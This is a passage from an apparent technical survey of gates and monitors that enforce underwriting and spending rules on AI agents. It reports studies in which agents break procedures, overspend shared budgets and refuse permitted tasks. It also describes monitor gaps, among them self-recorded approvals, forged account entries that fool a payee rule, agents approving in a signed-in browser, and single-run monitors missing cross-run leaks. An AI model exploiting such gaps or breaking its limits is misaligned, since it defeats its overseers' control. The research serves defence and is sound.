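Holding a binding is more awkward because the agent would get a stand-in policy number and might put it in a letter to the broker. Under Kairos's rules, nothing derived from a stand-in may leave until the monitor has resolved the held action, so the monitor would have to decide on the binding before the letter could go out. When the monitor refuses an action, it can discard the files but can't erase the agent's memory of having done it, so it has to tell the agent that the action never happened.

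On a standard set of simulated office tasks, the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos, but only 42.7% when the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. Deferral helps less when later steps depend on several deferred effects.

These results don't show how well Kairos would enforce a referral rule. Hempel and colleagues note that no existing benchmark builds an attack from individually legitimate steps, which is how a compositional violation arises. The tests also used simulated tools with named actions. In real use, the monitor would receive web requests and file changes and would have to infer which request binds a policy, so its policy language can express fewer rules. A gate around the insurer's own tools could identify a bind action exactly but would miss anything the agent did by another route. An insurer could reasonably use both, with the virtual machine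 blocking other routes and the tool gate applying the underwriting rules.

### Would a fixed workflow do the same job?

A developer could avoid the need for a policy engine or a virtual machine by writing the underwriting process as a fixed sequence of steps. The program would keep running totals and check the insurer's rules before quoting and before binding. It would use a language model only to read documents and draft text.

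For the insurer's three rules on a single account, the objection is mostly right. The running totals are the same short list of values that Kaptein and colleagues would keep for an agent, and the comparisons are the same tests. The developer of a fixed workflow also knows every possible path, so she can check before launch that none reaches "bind" without passing the approval test. No gate around a free agent can match this advantage. Schneider's limits apply to monitors that observe only the steps of the current run, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* lists advance knowledge of a program's possible paths as a factor in what a monitor can enforce.

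This works if the steps rarely vary, documents can enter only at known points, and the model has no tools for quoting, binding or writing to brokers. Routine renewals for small shops probably meet these conditions. The developer still has to put the tests in the right places, because threshold laundering and authority creep can occur without an agent.

A fixed workflow can't handle cases that the developer didn't foresee. If the furniture maker's inspection report mentions a sprinkler system that was out of service in March, an agent could look for the repair certificate, find that the contractor has changed its name, and ask the broker a specific question. A fixed workflow would have no step for this and would send the file to an underwriter, which is safe but leaves her with the work that the insurer wanted the agent to do.

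Hempel and colleagues also tested CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program for each task before it starts and then follows it. The agent completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 82.7% without any defence. An insurer that fixed its workflow in advance would probably see a smaller drop. CaMeL also restricts the flow of data, which accounts for some of the failures, and it has to produce a new plan for every task, whereas an insurer's developers would write one workflow and improve it over thousands of similar accounts.

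The insurer can also let the agent choose how to investigate an account, and fix only the steps that commit the insurer, which are quoting and binding. The main difference from a full workflow is how the totals stay current. A workflow updates the claims total at the step that reads claims, but an agent choosing its own steps might find a claim anywhere, such as in an unrelated email. The tools that open documents therefore have to report every claim to the gate, whatever the agent is working on at the time.

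## What experiments show about agents held to such rules

Since late 2025, several research groups have tested agents with gates that read the history of a run. Most tests used simulated shops, airlines and public offices, where breaking a rule harms nobody and the researchers know the right outcome in advance. Two groups built underwriting prototypes, but neither tested them on live business.

### How well agents follow a procedure unaided

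An insurer needs a gate only if its agents would otherwise break the rules. In tests published in July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez measured how often agents do so. They used twelve procedures modelled on common agent tasks, such as fetching records page by page and checking each one. The procedures need between two and fifty tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic under names like "tool_a", so a model can't rely on knowledge of the subject. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, each did 360 runs without enforcement.

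The compliance score is the weighted share of a procedure's rules that an agent followed in a run. Average scores ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B. The models usually made the right number of calls but often made them in the wrong order. Pass rates on the checks of overall order ranged from 11.1% to 68.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the order checks, so an insurer that checked only the agent's premiums would miss most of these failures.

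Many of the failures to follow the required order appear to be shortcuts. A model sends several calls at once when the procedure requires them one after another, or it skips a lookup. This may not affect the answer when the tools do arithmetic, but an underwriting agent that requested a manager's approval and sent the quote in the same batch would break the referral rule, even if the manager approved a minute later.

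Elkoussy and Perez also asked three models where particular functions were defined in public software projects, and gave them tools for opening the files. Even when instructed to answer only from what they had found, each model gave a correct answer fully supported by the files in at most 4.1% of runs. The test was demanding, because a single name or number that no tool had returned made the whole answer count as unsupported.

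Closed commercial models from 2025 had mixed results on a different test. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They ran each of its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks three times. With the policy in the prompt but nothing enforcing it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policy in 93.0% of retail runs and GPT-5 in 91.9%. On the airline tasks, the figures were 70.0% and 71.3%. When the simulated customer pressed for something the retail policy forbids, Claude kept to the policy in only 23.5% of runs and GPT-5 in 70.6%, though these figures are rough because there were just 17 such scenarios.

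A single compliance figure can also hide which rule the agent broke. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs from a later version of the same benchmark against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7, an older model, did not complete any task without a violation in all four attempts. In 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs, it broke a rule against sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed without a violation in all four attempts rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the type of service. An insurer would want to count a missing approval separately from a breach like this.

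### Blocking a call before it runs

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a gate that checks each tool call before it runs. It adds the call to the trace and checks whether the extended trace can still satisfy the rules. To do this it uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If the call fails the check, the model has to produce a different one. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back and replace a single argument, but with a closed model it has to prompt again for the whole call. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error and takes no action.

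| Task and model | Runs that kept the rules, without and with Agent-C | Runs that also completed the task, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
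| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |

The last column doesn't count a run as completed if it broke a rule, even if it finished the task. Claude may have given the customer what they wanted against the policy in up to 7% of its unrestricted retail runs, so the rise from 76.5% to 80.5% doesn't show that more customers got what they asked for. On the airline tasks, 30% of Claude's unrestricted runs broke a rule. Agent-C prevented all of those violations, but completion rose by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of those runs seem to have complied with the policy but failed the task.

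For a regulated firm this is often an acceptable trade-off, and other guards did worse. Kamath and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call. The agent followed the rules in 77.1% of runs but completed the task within them in only 9.6%. With AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules, it followed the rules in 84.1% of runs and completed the task within them in 37.4%. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more with AgentSpec than with Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but it broke a rule in about a fifth of the AgentSpec runs.

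The solver adds delay. An ordinary task took Qwen3-32B 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it, an increase of 44%.

Xiao and colleagues found a much smaller delay with ContrAgent, a gate that updates a compact record of each rule's status after every action instead of re-examining the whole trace. They tested it live on seven simulated services, including a bank and a healthcare provider, with 40 tasks per service and three trials. The procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others. All the agents used gemini-2.5-flash.

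| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no gate | 91% | 32% | None (1.96 seconds in total) |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The agents in the first row had never received the procedure, so their 32% does not show disobedience. Comparing the gate with the prompt is more useful. An agent with the procedure in its prompt usually avoided forbidden tasks, but it also refused many permitted ones, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more conditions, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent behind ContrAgent completed all of them. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker version of the model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent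 still stopped 98%, although the weaker agent completed fewer of the permitted ones. An underwriting manual contains far more than ten conditions, so an insurer has good reason to move its firm limits from the prompt to a gate.

Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent. The code is public, so others can repeat the test.

### What a perfect score covers

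Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C allows keeps the trace within the rules. The proof applies to the rules as written and the events as recorded in the trace, and both can differ from what the firm intended.

The retail policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The Agent-C rule that Kamath and colleagues give for this policy accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, although the refund tool may well reject a stranger's card.

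The record of approvals has a similar weakness. Some of the rules require the customer to confirm before the agent changes anything, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called "action_confirmed" that writes the approval into the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so a perfect score shows only that it recorded a confirmation before acting, whether or not the customer gave one.

Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the data its tools use while it checks a call, so a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem could still arise.

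Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent's rule library to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, and it caught 75.1% of them. Correcting the most influential input by hand raised this only to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining misses to violations that no rule covered. For gemini-2.5-flash, the model used in the live test, the library caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. The recorded runs may contain harder cases, but the difference from the live test is a reason not to expect 98% elsewhere. The library raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

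### Warnings, forced stops and training

ContrAgent sends a blocked agent a message with the rule it would have broken, a short explanation and, where possible, the step it needs to take first. Most agents in the live test recovered after a block, but completion of the healthcare tasks fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the message, though it was free to do so.

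Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of responding to a violation. In the first, the gate blocks the call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. In the second, the gate ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores.

| Model | Unaided | Block and warn | Forced stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
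| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models. The other two, which already had the highest unaided scores, got worse. Agents rarely insisted on a call after it was blocked. Forced stops lowered the score for three models. The scoring counts each step that a stopped run doesn't reach as a breach. An insurer would see this differently, because no policy is bound if the run stops before that step, but someone would still need to take over the account.

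Stopping a run can also do damage, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge. Ending it mid-transaction may leave a firm's systems in an inconsistent state. If the insurer's gate ends a run after the quote has gone out, for example, the broker can still accept the quote, but no agent is working on the account. Elkoussy and Perez say they have no principled account of when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

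Researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to comply. They rewarded it mainly for its compliance score, with smaller rewards for correct answers and for staying close to a reference run. Its average score on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. It also improved on two procedures that were absent from the training data, which suggests it learned something general about following steps. Such training could reduce how often a gate blocks an agent, but a score of 0.775 is far too low for a firm to do without the gate. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on larger models.

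### Rules that recorded runs can't test

Testing rules on runs that other researchers have already recorded would take fewer resources than running new agents. Kekatos and colleagues tried this but found the recordings often lack the events the rules depend on. They ran no agents, so they could not measure how the rules affect task completion or delay.

One study tested five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something or moving money. It applied them to replayed GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders try to mislead an office agent. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks (1,354 of 1,931), but also 29.3% of ordinary runs (36 of 123). On STAC, a collection of 483 harmful sequences, they flagged the final harmful step in 71.8%. Four separate checking programs flagged the same number of STAC sequences, so a programming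 error is unlikely to explain the result.

However, the AgentDojo runs contained no approvals, so a rule that requires an approval before any payment will flag every payment, whatever happened earlier. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple list of risky words would have produced the same results.

A more useful rule needed only information in the recordings and flagged a payment if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account data. On the banking tasks, this payee rule flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of ordinary runs, compared with 79.2% and 44.0% for the general payment rule. The percentages for ordinary runs are based on only 25 runs by GPT-4o, but across 700 ordinary banking runs from many models, the payee rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the general rule.

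This rule depends on the history being genuine. When Kekatos and colleagues added text that looked like an existing account entry, the naive version of the rule accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. The fix defeated every version of the trick they tried, without reducing detection or increasing false alarms. Both versions gave identical results on the original recordings, so a firm that tested its rules only on ordinary runs would miss the flaw in the naive version.

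AgentDojo lacks approvals because the user gives all the instructions in one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In τ-bench the customer can reply to what the agent proposes, and 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs contain the customer's permission before the agent makes a change. But the recordings have no attack labels, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure detection on them. They suggest that a future benchmark combine the two designs and record twelve facts about each event, including the time, an approval identifier, and the state before and after the action.

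The choice of rules also has a large effect. Both Kekatos and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues tested rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records. The five general rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe records, while ContrAgent caught 87.0%. But Xiao and colleagues drew their rules from R-Judge's own list of risks, and some of ContrAgent's tests can also match patterns in text. An insurer should expect to write rules for its own business and test them on cases it didn't use to write them.

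### Two underwriting prototypes

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the furniture maker's case. Roy and Singh's agent can recommend a decision but has no output field for binding a policy. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 commercial underwriting cases from an expert-validated dataset. In one version, a second instance of the model challenged the draft recommendation before it went to the underwriter.

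The agent's decisions matched the experts' in 96% of cases with the critic, compared with 92% without it. The share of cases with invented details fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. The agent wrongly recommended binding 5 accounts, down from 18, and the design relies on the underwriter to catch those five. The critic added about five minutes to a median time of fifteen minutes.

Roy and Singh also ran 25 tests of the agent's authority. The agent suggested actions beyond its authority in seven tests without the critic and in none with it. The missing field prevents the agent from binding through its output, but not from overstepping in what it writes. Finding no failures in 25 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. The cases were curated rather than taken from an insurer's daily work, so Roy and Singh describe their results as an upper bound on performance in production.

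Singh and Bhowmick's prototype has ten coded rules for commercial property and vehicle insurance. Six are hard stops, including a $10 million limit on insured value, and four are warnings that only lower the system's confidence. An account goes to a human if confidence falls below 0.80, or if it triggers a hard stop, whatever the confidence level. One hard stop applies to any driver with two or more major violations in three years. In one example, a courier firm's main driver has three, so the account goes to a human and the pricing agent never runs.

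On 20 synthetic submissions, the prototype enforced every hard stop correctly but got only 70% of the cases right overall. Most of its errors involved rules that call for judgement. With so few cases, the hard-stop result mainly shows that the code works.

As with the insured value, a language model extracts the number that the code compares with the limit. In the courier example, the model identifies which violations are major and which fall within the three years before the code makes that comparison. The number comes from the submission because the prototype has only a stand-in for a link to official driving records. If the courier firm left two of the violations off its application, the account would pass the hard stop. Singh and Bhowmick plan to have the rules use verified outside records instead.

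## Limits that span several runs, agents or customers

The furniture maker's insurer can enforce its three rules by testing one account at a time. Firms also limit what their agents do in total, across separate tasks and customers. Kurady and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. If the agent makes three $90 purchases in a day, none needs approval, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. A gate that tests only the current purchase can't prevent this cumulative sum violation, because the third purchase looks the same as the first.

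Insurers have a similar problem when they cover many properties in one area. Suppose the furniture maker's factory is on a flood plain where the insurer wants to cover no more than $30 million of property. Every policy there could be within the agent's $10 million limit while the total far exceeds $30 million.

An American rule on reporting cash, decades older than AI agents, is a legal version of such a limit. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. *Aggregation*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they bring in, or pay out, more than $10,000 in one business day. All its domestic branches count together, so a customer who deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on the same day triggers a report. A 1987 notice to brokers on the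 website of FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes how the Treasury turned an instruction on the reporting form into this kind of rule.

The bank only has to file a report, so it can add up the day's cash after closing. A spending limit is harder to enforce because the total has to be right before each purchase.

### What belongs in the total

The firm first has to choose the period a limit covers. If the purchasing agent's $250 limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $250 at 23:55 and another $250 ten minutes later. A rolling limit, which always covers the previous 24 hours, prevents this. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend their owner's money, with rolling daily and weekly limits. Even so, Wang warns that an agent allowed to spend only during certain hours could use up the whole remaining budget within seconds of those hours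 starting. The American cash rule counts deposits made at night or over a weekend towards the next business day.

The firm also has to decide which amounts to add together. Wang's protocol keeps a separate limit for each currency and does not convert between currencies, so an agent with a limit in dollars and another in euros can spend both in full.

Deciding whose transactions belong together is usually harder. FinCEN (2001), the Treasury bureau that administers the cash rule, ruled that the answer depends on all the facts and circumstances. A bank does not have to combine two companies' transactions just because they have the same owner, although common ownership can matter alongside other facts. After banks asked for more help, FinCEN issued *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), under which separate companies are presumed independent unless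 there are signs to the contrary, such as shared staff, shared premises or mingled funds.

An insurer's agents would face the same question if the furniture maker's owner owned the warehouse through a second company. A program can add up the insured values only after someone has decided whether the limit applies to each company or to the group, and has recorded which companies belong to which group. Kurady and colleagues point out that aliases and multiple accounts can make the total wrong even when the firm has kept every trace in full. Treating two unrelated firms with similar names as one is the opposite mistake, and it sends good business to a manager unnecessarily.

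The cash rule covers only links that the bank knows about. An insurer, however, owes both claims if the factory and the warehouse flood together, even if it missed the link between them. When a match is doubtful, the insurer could calculate the total with and without it, and ask a person only if including the match would take the total over the limit.

The cash threshold is still $10,000, but the Treasury is considering a higher one that takes account of how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. A program would then have to look up the customer's history to determine both the limit and the total.

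### Reserving an amount before spending it

Even when the recorded total is correct, several agents using it at once can exceed a spending limit. Suppose a firm's agents have spent $170 of a $250 daily limit, and two of them each want to spend $60. Both read the total as $170 and calculate that their own purchase would bring it to $230. Both go ahead, which brings the total to $290.

A reservation prevents this by setting the money aside at the moment of the check:

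| Event | Without reservations | With reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks to spend $60 | The gate reads $170 and allows it | The gate reads $170, allows it and raises the total to $230 |
| Agent B asks to spend $60 | The gate still reads $170 and allows it | The gate reads $230 and refuses, because $290 is over the limit |
| The agents pay | The total reaches $290 | Only A pays, and the total stays at $230 |

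The check and the reservation must happen as one operation, or the time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem returns. In Wang's protocol, the component that holds the budget handles no other request between the two. It counts the reserved money as spent when it signs the payment, and releases the money only if signing fails, because the agent could still send a signed payment after it has left the component.

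Failures make it harder to know when to release a reservation. Suppose A's payment gets no reply. If the ledger cancels the reservation after a minute, the total drops back to $170 and B can spend $60. A's payment may then go through late, bringing the total to $290 again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes that the ledger keep counting the amount against the budget while the outcome is uncertain, and release it only on verified evidence that the payment had no effect. If nobody can ever find out, the ledger can write the amount off, so the agents lose some of their budget but can't spend it twice.

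The reservation also has to cover the largest charge the supplier could make. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that some payment providers let a charge exceed its limit by a set tolerance. If a supplier may charge 10% more than the order, the gate should reserve $66 for a $60 purchase before it issues the payment instruction.

It is better for the insurer to reserve the amount of a policy when the quote goes out, and release it if the quote lapses, than to wait until binding. Suppose the insurer already covers $20 million of property on the flood plain, and two agents are each working on a quote for a $6 million factory. Each quote alone would take the total to $26 million, but if both brokers accept, the total would be $32 million. If that exceeds the limit, a gate at binding would stop the second policy, but the insurer would have to go back on a quote that a broker had accepted.

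Reserving the full insured value for every quote uses up the insurer's flood-plain limit on quotes that brokers never accept. If brokers usually accept one quote in three, the insurer might reserve only a third of each insured value. That works at the usual acceptance rate, but the insurer could exceed its limit if a competitor leaves the market and every broker accepts in the same week.

Agents that react to the same event can together exceed a firm's limit even when each stays within its own. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, at a firm that wants no more than $250,000 at risk over a trading day. A supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once. With a limit on each order and on each agent's rate of ordering, the agents exceeded the firm's limit in all 300 runs, and the amount at risk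 averaged 2.4 times the limit. The firm stayed within its limit with ten agents, but with a thousand the amount at risk was 48 times the limit.

A shared ledger with reservations kept every run within the limit by refusing most of the rush of orders after the alert. It let through only 14% of them, compared with all the routine orders before the alert. Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times when it detected them late.

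These multiples depend on the demand that Mohammadi assumed, so they aren't predictions for a real firm. The ledger reserved 52% of each order's value, assuming the firm could usually recover the rest. Mohammadi found that losses could exceed the limit when that assumption was wrong or when many orders went bad together. An insurer that reserved a third of each quote would run the same risk.

### One ledger or separate allowances

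Showing every agent the running total and telling it to stop at the limit may not keep a team within a shared budget. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested a team of three agents that planned, carried out and checked a task, with 20 command runs allowed for the whole team. The team overspent in all five trials, using about three times its budget. When the agents could see the live count, they still overspent in four of five trials. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, every trial stopped at exactly 20, and the team's average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials per arrangement is very few, but the design of the software limit makes stopping at 20 close to guaranteed.

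A firm can instead divide the limit in advance, for example by giving two agents $125 each, so that neither needs to know what the other has spent. *Concordat* (2026) describes a programming library that applies this when one agent hands work to another. The library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's, so they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another agent. Wang's protocol also debits the parent agent for everything its sub-agents spend.

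Separate allowances leave money unused when demand is uneven, so one agent can run out while another has $125 it doesn't need. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10–15% of the total as a reserve and returning unused allowances to a shared pool as agents finish. The pool then needs the same reservations as any other shared total.

A single ledger is more flexible, but every agent depends on it. Mohammadi's ledger took 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm an amount, but it ran only in one machine's memory and saved nothing to disk. A firm that runs agents on several servers has to keep their totals consistent when the network fails. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, leaves that problem to future work. An ordinary database with one row for the total would probably be enough for the insurer's flood plain, where a few agents bind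 a few policies an hour.

Organisations also have to decide whether approved exceptions count towards an agent's ordinary budget. If a manager approves a $200 purchase, Wang's protocol deducts $200 from that budget. Mohammadi would charge it to a separate, audited allowance, so the agent could still spend its usual $250. Wang's approach is safer when the limit is meant to cap the firm's total losses, as in the flood plain example. Mohammadi's makes more sense when the limit is meant to restrict what the agent does without supervision.

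### Rules that no single run can break

A daily limit covers many runs, but a firm can test it by treating the day's purchases as one history and keeping a total. This method doesn't work for a rule that like cases must be treated alike. Suppose the insurer's agent quotes $18,000 for the furniture maker and $21,000 for another company with the same trade, the same kind of building and the same losses. Either price might be reasonable, so neither trace contains a mistake, and the problem appears only when someone compares the two quotes.

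Computer scientists call such a rule a *hyperproperty*. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) defines this as a requirement on a set of runs, and testing it means comparing them. Each run keeps or breaks an ordinary rule, or *trace property*, by itself.

The scheduling assistant whose offers may not depend on why its user is busy is subject to a rule of this kind. In slightly simplified form, Pandey and colleagues write it as:

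```
for every two runs t and u:
    if   public(t) = public(u)
    and  authorised(t) = authorised(u)
    then disclosed(t) = disclosed(u)
```

Here `public` is the task and other open information, `authorised` is the private information the agent may use for this purpose (which slots are free), and `disclosed` is the features of the agent's message that matter to the policy (which slots it offers, to whom and with what reasons). If two runs have the same `public` and `authorised` information but differ in `disclosed`, information the agent may not use could have caused the difference.

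Pandey and colleagues then prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time can't enforce this rule without false alarms. The proof is short:

1. Take any single run. The only run to compare it with is itself, and it discloses the same as itself, so a single run always complies.
2. A monitor that never raises a false alarm never flags a compliant run.
3. Such a monitor therefore never flags any run, and it misses every breach.

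The result doesn't depend on how the monitor classifies runs, so a better language model would not help. It also means any single-run monitor that catches a breach must sometimes flag a run that isn't part of one.

The nine language models almost never blocked the scheduling case when they judged it one action at a time. Laxity doesn't explain this, because all nine blocked an obvious breach, an agent forwarding information to an outsider, in all 30 trials. Kimi-K2.6's few blocks look like general caution, since DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked the harmless control twice and never blocked the scheduling case. The proof had already ruled out detection without false alarms, so the experiment mainly adds that these models didn't compensate for their missing information by blocking more often. Llama-4-Maverick's misses even when given both runs show that comparing runs still requires a capable model.

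Pandey and colleagues' live test with the Qwen3 agent concerns a different kind of rule. The agent broke a cumulative limit, like the $250-a-day limit, by disclosing too much in total within a single run. The test supports keeping totals but has no bearing on the proof.

### What the proof leaves alone

A gate that reads an account's history can exactly enforce the insurer's referral threshold, authority limit and approval rule, because all three concern only that history. Most rules in an underwriting manual are like this. The proof matters for duties of equal treatment and for limits on how an agent may use confidential information.

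Even there, a firm can accept false alarms. A monitor that blocks every message the scheduling assistant tries to send after reading why its user is busy would catch every leak, but it would also block most of the assistant's legitimate work. A person would have to review each blocked message, and she too would see only one run.

Prevention is often easier than detection. If the assistant receives a calendar that shows only which slots are free, its offers can't depend on why the other slots are taken. Pandey and colleagues note that this requires an extra run to prepare the offer and gives up any benefit the hidden information would have had. The insurer could similarly give its pricing agent a list of approved rating factors and withhold the rest of the file, but the agent would then miss the broker's remark about solvents in the warehouse.

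Withholding a fact from an agent doesn't help if another fact reveals it. A home insurer might hide applicants' ethnicity from its agent but leave in the postcode, which can reveal much the same thing. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether the insurer has listed the postcode as information the agent may use. If it has, applicants from different districts don't count as like cases, and the formula permits any difference in their prices. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that drawing up this list can take considerable human judgement. Most disputes about fairness would also arise over what the list includes.

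### Comparing runs

The most direct comparison uses paired test cases. The insurer copies a file, changes only a fact that should not matter, and gives both versions to the agent. One pair proves little because a language model's answers vary by chance. The agent might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next without considering the user's reasons. The insurer therefore needs to run each version many times and check whether the answers differ between versions more often than chance would explain.

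Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the free and busy slots the same, changed only the hidden reason, alternated the two versions and fixed their analysis plan in advance. They also checked that the agent usually did share some availability, because an agent that refused to answer would also have leaked nothing. They found no leak in 80 episodes, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%.

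Their first analysis had found a difference between the two versions. It was statistically significant and stayed the same when they repeated the analysis with different random seeds. But when they read the agent's messages, they saw that both versions offered identical slots. The analysis program had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one version's messages. An insurer that compared the full text of its quotes would find differences like this all the time, so it should decide beforehand what to compare, such as the price, the exclusions and whether the agent referred the account.

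Detecting a small difference takes many runs. If the agent refers 10% of one version and 15% of the other, the insurer would need about 700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is practical if the agent takes a few minutes per file, but not if a person has to prepare every pair by hand.

An insurer can also audit its past decisions by grouping similar accounts and comparing their prices. This uses real cases, including combinations nobody would have thought to test. But no two real accounts are alike in every respect, so an unexplained price gap may come from something the auditor left out. The audit also finds a pattern in a group without showing which customers paid too much, so the insurer would have to reprice the group or rerun individual files with the suspect fact changed.

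Doing the comparison live is harder. Chalupa and colleagues explain that the number of runs still to come is unknown, and the run needed for comparison may never occur. Suppose a rule requires every run that starts from secret data to look the same from outside as some run that starts from public data. The monitor can never report a breach, because a matching run might still occur. They let the monitor construct the comparison run itself, using a procedure that the rule's author supplies. They tested this on problems in computer security and concurrent programming, not on language models.

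The insurer could use a constructed run by pricing each account twice before quoting, changing the protected fact the second time, and holding the quote if the prices differ. This doubles the pricing work, and chance variation would hold up some quotes that the protected fact had not affected. The method would suit a few large decisions better than thousands of small ones.

None of the six published guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs in any of these ways, so a firm that uses one of them is relying on the model to follow such rules. A clean result for one model is weak evidence about the next, so the firm should repeat the paired tests whenever the model changes.

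## Human review as an enforced step

If the furniture maker's losses exceed $250,000, the gate holds the quote until an underwriting manager has approved the account. The software can ensure that the right person approves the right file before the quote goes out, but it can't make her read the file carefully or decide sensibly.

Major agent platforms now let an agent pause before a consequential action, show a person structured information, and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or let them change its details and add information before it runs. An underwriting manager will often want to change the terms, for example by accepting the factory at a higher premium. The gate then has to check that the agent carries out the manager's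 terms and not the ones it first proposed.

### What software can verify about an approval

| Question | Evidence | Can a gate test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person with enough authority approve? | Her sign-in and her written authority on that date | Yes |
| Did she approve the current version of the case? | The version of the file she opened | Yes |
| Did she approve before the commitment? | The order of events in the trace | Yes |
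| Did someone else prepare the case? | The names of everyone who shaped the file | Yes, if the trace includes them |
| Did she read the source documents? | Which documents she opened, and for how long | Only that she opened them |
| Did she judge the case well? | None at the time | No |

The approval formula already covers authority, version and order, but the rule that nobody may approve their own work needs more care when an agent prepares the case. A test that compares the approver's name with the preparer's would always pass, because the preparer is software. If an underwriter tells an agent to build the case for an account she wants to win, corrects its draft twice and then approves the result, the test would pass even though only one person has judged the account.

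The test should therefore treat the person the agent worked for, and anyone who edited the file, as preparers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes that each agent carry a token naming the person it acts for, which would let the gate identify that person as a preparer. The detector proposed by Kurady and colleagues would also check the trace against separation-of-duty rules.

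An agent that works in the underwriter's signed-in browser could press "approve" for her. To prevent this, the insurer can require her to authenticate again for each approval with a security key that the agent can't operate.

The time a reviewer takes gives only a rough idea of how well she judged the case. An approval four seconds after she opened a 60-page file is suspicious, but a twenty-minute gap could mean that she read carefully or that she was on the phone.

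### How faithful summaries can mislead a reviewer

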